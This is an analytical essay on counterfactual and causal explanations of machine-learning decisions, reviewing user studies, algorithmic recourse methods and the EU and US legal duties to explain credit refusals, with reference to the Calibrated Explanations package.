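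The second experiment asked 173 people to imagine that each new case described their own situation, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time the counterfactual group did better, in that their decisions matched the app's more often. The effect was small (a partial eta squared of 0.03) and varied between cases. Counterfactual explanations led by more than five percentage points in eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations in six.

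Counterfactual explanations helped more when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, and causal ones helped more when the outcome was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when the actual outcome is good ("she would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation does it when the actual outcome is bad.

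If this holds for loans, a refused applicant might learn more from a factual explanation than from a counterfactual one. That would be a problem for research on counterfactuals, which mostly concerns refusals. But I would not rely much on this finding yet, because it comes from a follow-up analysis of one experiment.

 The researchers had also excluded 49 people with strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink.

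In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 participants, the app got every case wrong. People found its explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers about alcohol matched the app's less often. They could tell that something was wrong only when they knew the subject, so a doctor might spot an absurd rule about glucose that a patient would accept. Occasional errors would be harder to notice than those of an app that is always wrong.

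### Learning from repeated feedback

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested counterfactuals in an abstract game whose rules players had to work out over several rounds. After players made their choices, one group saw the closest counterfactuals and the other saw plausible ones, which also had to resemble real data.

The group with the closest counterfactuals learned the game faster, but researchers could not have seen this from the participants' ratings alone. When asked whether they understood the feedback, this group gave an average rating of 3.98, compared with 4.12 for the other group, and the difference was not significant. Their ratings of how well the game presented the feedback were also almost identical, at 4.10 and 4.15.

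People may learn more from the closest counterfactual because it shows where the output changes. Calibrated Explanations doesn't search for this point, so the result counts slightly against its numerical rules. But players of an abstract game have no background knowledge that would help them recognise an implausible suggestion. Plausibility could matter more in decisions about loans or medicine.

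In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI interview with Ulrike Kuhl* (2023), Kuhl reported that in a later study, "upward" counterfactuals, which describe how a result could have been better, were associated with higher motivation, satisfaction and performance. Kuhl suggests this is due to "regulatory fit", the idea that people work better when feedback matches the direction of their goal.

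This seems to conflict with Celar and Byrne's finding that explanations helped more when they mentioned a bad outcome. Regulatory fit could account for both results, since people deciding whether to drive want to avoid harm, while players of a game want to do better. Either way, it seems to matter to people whether a counterfactual describes a better or worse outcome, and ranking by impact ignores this. It can show a loan applicant a fall in income first, even though that change would move them further from their goal.

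### What people read into an explanation

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom and models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of how two features affect the prediction, a list of feature importances, and a counterfactual. The counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted low risk for a glucose of 150 and a body mass index of 30.

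For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but not the other. A counterfactual, for example, doesn't show how important the changed features are to the model, so the right answer to a statement about their importance is "cannot infer".

Participants understood the chart and the feature importances best, but also over-interpreted them most. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The comparison between formats is less certain than the general pattern, because each explanation needed its own statements and some may have been harder than others.

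Rules ranked by impact might not share this advantage of ordinary counterfactuals, because a list with the largest effects at the top looks much like a list of feature importances, and readers may treat it as one.

Satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal such mistakes, since someone who misreads an explanation can still be pleased with it. Researchers still rely on ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared computed measures of quality with ratings from 167 participants, who each rated 12 counterfactuals on five dimensions, including satisfaction. This comparison can show whether the measures match people's impressions, but not whether the measures or the ratings predict what people can do.

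### How many alternatives, and in what order

Showing several counterfactuals seems better than showing one. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory study of loan decisions with 112 participants. Those who saw several counterfactuals scored higher on objective understanding and satisfaction than those who saw one.

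More control over the counterfactuals doesn't necessarily help people. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), 64 students had half an hour to work out how a model used five features, labelled only A to E. They could request sets of ten counterfactuals from a modified version of DiCE as often as they liked. One group could choose which features the program should prefer to change or leave alone, a second got random settings, and a third got fixed ones.

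The three groups did not differ in objective understanding or satisfaction. The group with fixed settings rated its own understanding highest, and the group with the most control reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that users will benefit from all the filters and ranking weights in the Calibrated Explanations package.

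*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closest to testing a ranked list. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Students had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course would add one star. The counsellor could choose up to four courses and had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

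The explanation was either a counterfactual, which gave the stars that would have been enough, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The program that generated the explanations had no information about the timetable. In some cases, which the researchers called misaligned, following the counterfactual took three semesters, although another combination of courses would have taken two.

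One further experiment compared the ranked list with a bar chart of the skills' importance, and another compared it with a pair of counterfactuals. Each had 100 to 102 participants, who saw both formats. In each cell of the table, the second figure is for the ranked list.

| Compared with the ranked list | Accepted applications | Semesters needed, misaligned cases | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
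| One counterfactual | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.90 and 2.47 | 74% and 26% |
| Bar chart of importance | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.62 and 2.52 | 76% and 24% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.95 and 2.36 | 75% and 25% |

Each time, about three quarters of participants preferred the other format to the ranked list. But the list led to faster plans in misaligned cases, and only the pair of counterfactuals led to significantly more acceptances. Most people followed a counterfactual closely, even when it was slow. People with the list more often considered the timetable and moved on to the second skill when courses in the first came too late.

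Upadhyay and colleagues emphasise speed and conclude that counterfactuals may be the wrong format for people who want to reverse a decision. The third experiment makes this less clear, because far more applications succeeded with two counterfactuals, and the count of semesters leaves out failed applications. If a failed application is worse than an extra semester, two counterfactuals were the better choice overall. They were also faster than the list when one of the two suggestions fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters compared with 2.34).

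The model was also unusually well suited to the ranked list. It was a logistic regression, in which an extra star in a given skill always adds the same amount to the score, so a single ranking of the skills is correct for every student. In a random forest, the most useful change can differ from person to person, so a general list of important features could mislead some people.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the order itself. Nobody saw the same list of skills in a shuffled order, so the benefit could have come from knowing which skills mattered at all. The order of the two counterfactuals was random. Kölmel and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Bove and colleagues in which an interface that let people sort features by rank increased satisfaction but not objective understanding. This suggests that people may like a ranking without learning more from it.

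No published experiment appears to have tested ranking by impact with users. A simple, direct test could show two groups the same rules for the same cases, one in order of impact and the other in the order of the package's default plot, and ask participants to find a change that reverses the decision. Some cases should have a base probability below 0.75 for the predicted class, so that the test includes lists whose top rule by impact only strengthens the decision.

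## Whether a person can act on a rule

A person can read a rule correctly, act on it, and still not get the prediction it gives. The rule "if housing were owned, the probability of refusal would be 0.327" describes a copy of the applicant who owns a home but has the same savings, debts and income. Someone who bought a home would probably spend most of their savings on the deposit and take on a mortgage. The model would then score an applicant with lower savings and more debt than the one in the rule, and might still predict refusal.

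Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that counterfactuals describe only a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality", so a program can produce them without information about what causes what. They also suggested computing changes in income together with changes in career, to keep the altered case realistic.

### When one change causes another

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. If the balance stays the same, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 to be approved.

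But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance:

$$\text{balance} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U$$

Here $U$ stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. For this applicant, $U = 25{,}000 - 22{,}500 = 2{,}500$. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and another $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 closes the gap.

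| Salary | Total if the balance stays at $25,000 | Balance after saving as usual | Total after saving as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| $85,000 | $210,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| $90,000 | $215,000 | $29,500 | $237,500 |
| $95,000 | $220,000 | $31,000 | $250,000 |
| $100,000 | $225,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 |

Suppose Calibrated Explanations formed the rule "salary > 80,000" from probes at $85,000, $90,000 and $95,000, and the model refused all three. The rule would suggest that a raise of this size isn't enough. But an applicant who got any of these salaries and saved as usual would get the loan. The rule is still correct about the model, since an applicant who spent the whole raise would be refused.

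A counterfactual can also recommend a change that fails to improve the prediction because it affects another feature. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a higher yield from a rice paddy. A counterfactual might recommend a higher site, but if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move might not improve the predicted yield.

Acting on a counterfactual generally produces the case it describes only if no other feature depends on the ones the person changes. In the loan example, the bank balance meets this condition, so raising it to $30,000 works exactly as predicted. The salary doesn't, because the bank balance depends on it. An applicant who raised their salary to $100,000 would still get the loan, but a smaller raise would have been enough.

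Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the cheapest set of actions instead of the nearest altered case:

1. Use the person's current data to work out their background values, such as $U$.
2. Set the features they would act on to new values.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on those.
4. Run the model on the result, and keep the cheapest actions that change the decision.

A causal recommendation requires the equations that connect the features, and a lender rarely knows them. If the applicant saved only 10% of any raise, a salary of $85,000 would bring the total to $215,000, and the lender would refuse again. The advice to reach a salary of $100,000 would work at any savings rate, including zero. A causal recommendation based on the wrong equation can therefore be worse than a counterfactual that ignores causes. An applicant who can estimate the side effects of an action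 can avoid both problems by entering all the new values and running the model once.

### Changing the prediction or the outcome

An action can change the prediction without changing the real outcome. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a change in the prediction "acceptance" and a change in the outcome "improvement". They point out that counterfactual explanations and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues both target only acceptance.

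For the diabetes patient from the earlier sections, a glucose value below 152.5 might change the prediction to "non-diabetic". Fasting before the test might lower one reading enough to change the prediction, but the patient would be just as likely to have the disease.

The people in the calibration set hadn't lowered their glucose to get a better score, so a calibrated probability of 0.49 isn't necessarily the patient's chance of having diabetes after lowering theirs. Calibration makes it easier to mistake the probability for that chance.

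König and colleagues use causal knowledge to recommend actions that improve a person's actual outcome, even if the current model would still reject them. They then show how the decision-maker can build a system that, on average, accepts people who improve. This is a sensible goal for a lender, which loses money if applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. It is less useful to an applicant who needs a loan now and can't make the lender replace its model.

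### Ranking by cause instead of impact

Some methods rank features by how much they caused the decision. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) defines two such scores, one of which, COUNTER, is the probability that a randomly drawn alternative value changes the class on its own. For the loan applicant, both alternatives to renting change the class. Of the ten calibration incomes outside the applicant's bin, only the six above 40 change it, assuming all values on each side behave like the probes. If values are drawn only from these alternatives, housing scores 1 and income scores 0.6, whereas the ranking by impact puts "income < 28" first.

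The RESP score is also above zero for features that matter only in combination. A feature's score is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that must change before changing that feature can change the class. Suppose again that a bank requires both an income above 40 and a debt below 10. For an applicant who fails both conditions, income and debt each score 1/2, although neither would have a rule of its own.

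Both scores cover only causes within the model, not how features affect each other in the real world. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) adds a causal diagram showing which features influence others. It scores a feature value by necessity (whether the decision would have been different without it) and sufficiency (whether introducing it would be enough to produce the decision). The diagram and historical data can bound these scores even when the full causal equations are unknown.

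A newer method, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), also accounts for the steps that led to a decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate it with an imaginary "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not alter the decision, because the bank would then check her score and reject her, and neither would changing only her credit, because the bank would not check it. Calibrated Explanations would therefore produce no rule for either feature.

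Urbaniak and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, and then change her gender. A man who hadn't failed a check would get the loan, so her gender caused the rejection. PCI turns this reasoning into a score:

1. Draw one or more features to test, and a set of other facts (the "witnesses") to keep at their actual values.
2. Draw alternative values for the tested features.
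3. Simulate whether the outcome changes under the new values, and whether it persists under the old ones.
4. Average the results over many draws.

The exact theory behind this approach requires checking whether any set of witnesses reveals an effect, and the search grows exponentially with the number of features. Averaging over random draws takes much less computation. PCI agreed with the exact theory in all ten checks on a small artificial model. Without witnesses, it wrongly ranked Alice's credit above her gender, as SHAP does.

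PCI needs a trained causal model, and several models may fit the same data but give different scores. The analyst also has to choose how often to draw each set of witnesses, and sampling can miss a rare but decisive one.

Alice's case also shows that no list of rules can identify which feature led a bank to reject her. A second bank might check credit first and ask about gender only if the credit is good. Both banks would approve the same people, men with good credit, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs would give the same explanation for Alice's rejection at both, even though the first bank rejected her for her gender and the second for her credit.

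Knowing the cause of a past decision doesn't tell someone what to do next. Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making*, rank possible actions by the probability that each would give the person the best outcome. This order can differ from a ranking by average effect. Suppose one action cuts everyone's interest rate by 1 percentage point, while another cuts it by 4 points for 40% of people and does nothing for the rest. The second has the larger average effect (1.6 points), but the first is better for 60% of people. Estimating these probabilities requires causal assumptions, and in some cases the data provide only bounds on them.

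### The hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify four assumptions that people make when they treat such explanations as useful advice. The most basic is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. But someone told to increase their income could change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours. If the model also uses length of employment, changing jobs resets that feature, so the higher salary may not be enough to change the decision. Waiting for a raise increases both features, so a smaller increase in income may be enough.

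Many methods also assume that the training data can be used to put different features on a common scale. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the same person would get different recommendations from the two lenders. Ranking by impact avoids this problem, but only because it ignores how large or difficult a change is.

A third assumption is that the decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to qualify for a loan. People may also undo their progress by changing a feature that the explanation didn't mention. The rules of Calibrated Explanations have an advantage here over methods that return only feature changes that alter the predicted class. An applicant who sees a rule showing that shorter employment makes refusal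 more likely would know not to change jobs, but the rule has to rank high enough for them to see it.

The fourth assumption is that the model stays the same, responds in a consistent direction and has only two outcomes. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so a rule may be out of date by the time the applicant has followed it. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour. A model might also favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot. And a rule about approval doesn't help someone who would accept the loan only at a low interest rate.

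Barocas and colleagues add that partial explanations give the decision-maker power, because someone has to choose what to leave out. For instance, a lender could explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. Whoever runs the Calibrated Explanations package can exclude features, limit the number of rules and choose the ranking without the applicant knowing.

### Understanding and contesting a decision

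These objections apply to rules as advice, but a rule can still help someone understand a decision or contest it, and a common reason to contest one is an error in the record. Suppose the bank recorded that an applicant rents when they own their home. Correcting the record changes nothing else about them, so the rule for "housing = owns" gives the calibrated prediction they should have had. If the error is in their income, the bank should run the model on the correct figure, because a rule for a numerical feature gives an average prediction.

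Features that nobody can change may be the most important ones for a complaint. Barocas and colleagues warn that a search for the easiest change might conceal that a decision depended largely on race. A list of single-feature rules could reveal this if it included race. A rule that changes race might lower the probability of refusal only from 0.591 to 0.55 and rank near the bottom of the list. The applicant could not act on that rule, but it could still be strong evidence of unequal treatment.

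The absence of a rule is much weaker evidence of equal treatment. If a model penalises part-time work, and more women than men work part-time, changing only the recorded sex would have no effect. That change leaves working hours the same, so it can't reveal the indirect disadvantage to women.

### Explanation duties in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in a central ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the data that the credit agency disclosed showed very good creditworthiness, which left the refusal unexplained. The law firm Pinsent Masons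 notes that the assessment itself counted as the automated decision, even though the phone company refused the contract.

The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release that the person must be able to understand which of their data the process used and how, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court says it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

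Counterfactual rules are close to what the court suggests, but the word "could" means they are a suitable form of explanation, not a required one. A ranked list would also need additions, starting with the decision threshold. If the agency decides on raw scores, calibrated probabilities may not match the procedure it applied. The list also omits features that have no effect on their own, even if the agency used them. Finally, 55 rules are too many for a concise explanation, so someone would have to select the relevant ones.

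The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as a high-risk use.

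Article 86 is formally in force, although the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

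The practical effect of Article 86 is uncertain. Chapter III, Section 1, which defines high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use before the Chapter III date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, the exemption would cover a bank that keeps using its current credit model unchanged. The courts may read it differently, but a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

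A ranked list would meet only part of this duty, because it could help explain the main elements of a decision but not how the loan officer used the model's output. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

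US law has long required lenders to explain why they refuse credit. According to Barocas and colleagues, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give specific reasons, in practice no more than four, and "must disclose the actual reasons for denial". Examples include "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender doesn't have to say how much a feature would need to change, or even in which direction.

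The 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change this duty. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule amends the provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and takes effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the same three subjects.

The change does affect what an applicant can do with an explanation. It removes disparate impact, where a neutral policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage, as a basis for claims under Regulation B. Rules showing that a model penalises part-time work would therefore be less useful in a complaint of sex discrimination than before. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change guts the agency's enforcement of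 fair lending.

The top rules in a list ranked by impact would make a poor refusal notice. The first rule for the loan applicant, "income < 28", isn't a reason for the refusal, so a lender would have to remove such rules before naming the remaining features.

Factual explanations are a better fit. The official guidance on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. The feature weight in Calibrated Explanations is a roughly similar comparison, between the base prediction and the average prediction over the feature's other values. With a single cut at an income of 40, the applicant's weights towards refusal would be 0.198 for housing and $0.591 - 0.462 = 0.129$ for income, so the notice would give these two as the reasons.

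Neither format is enough when features affect the decision only in combination, as income and debt do for the applicant who fails both conditions. The factual weights are also zero in that case, so the lender would need another method to find the actual reasons it must disclose.
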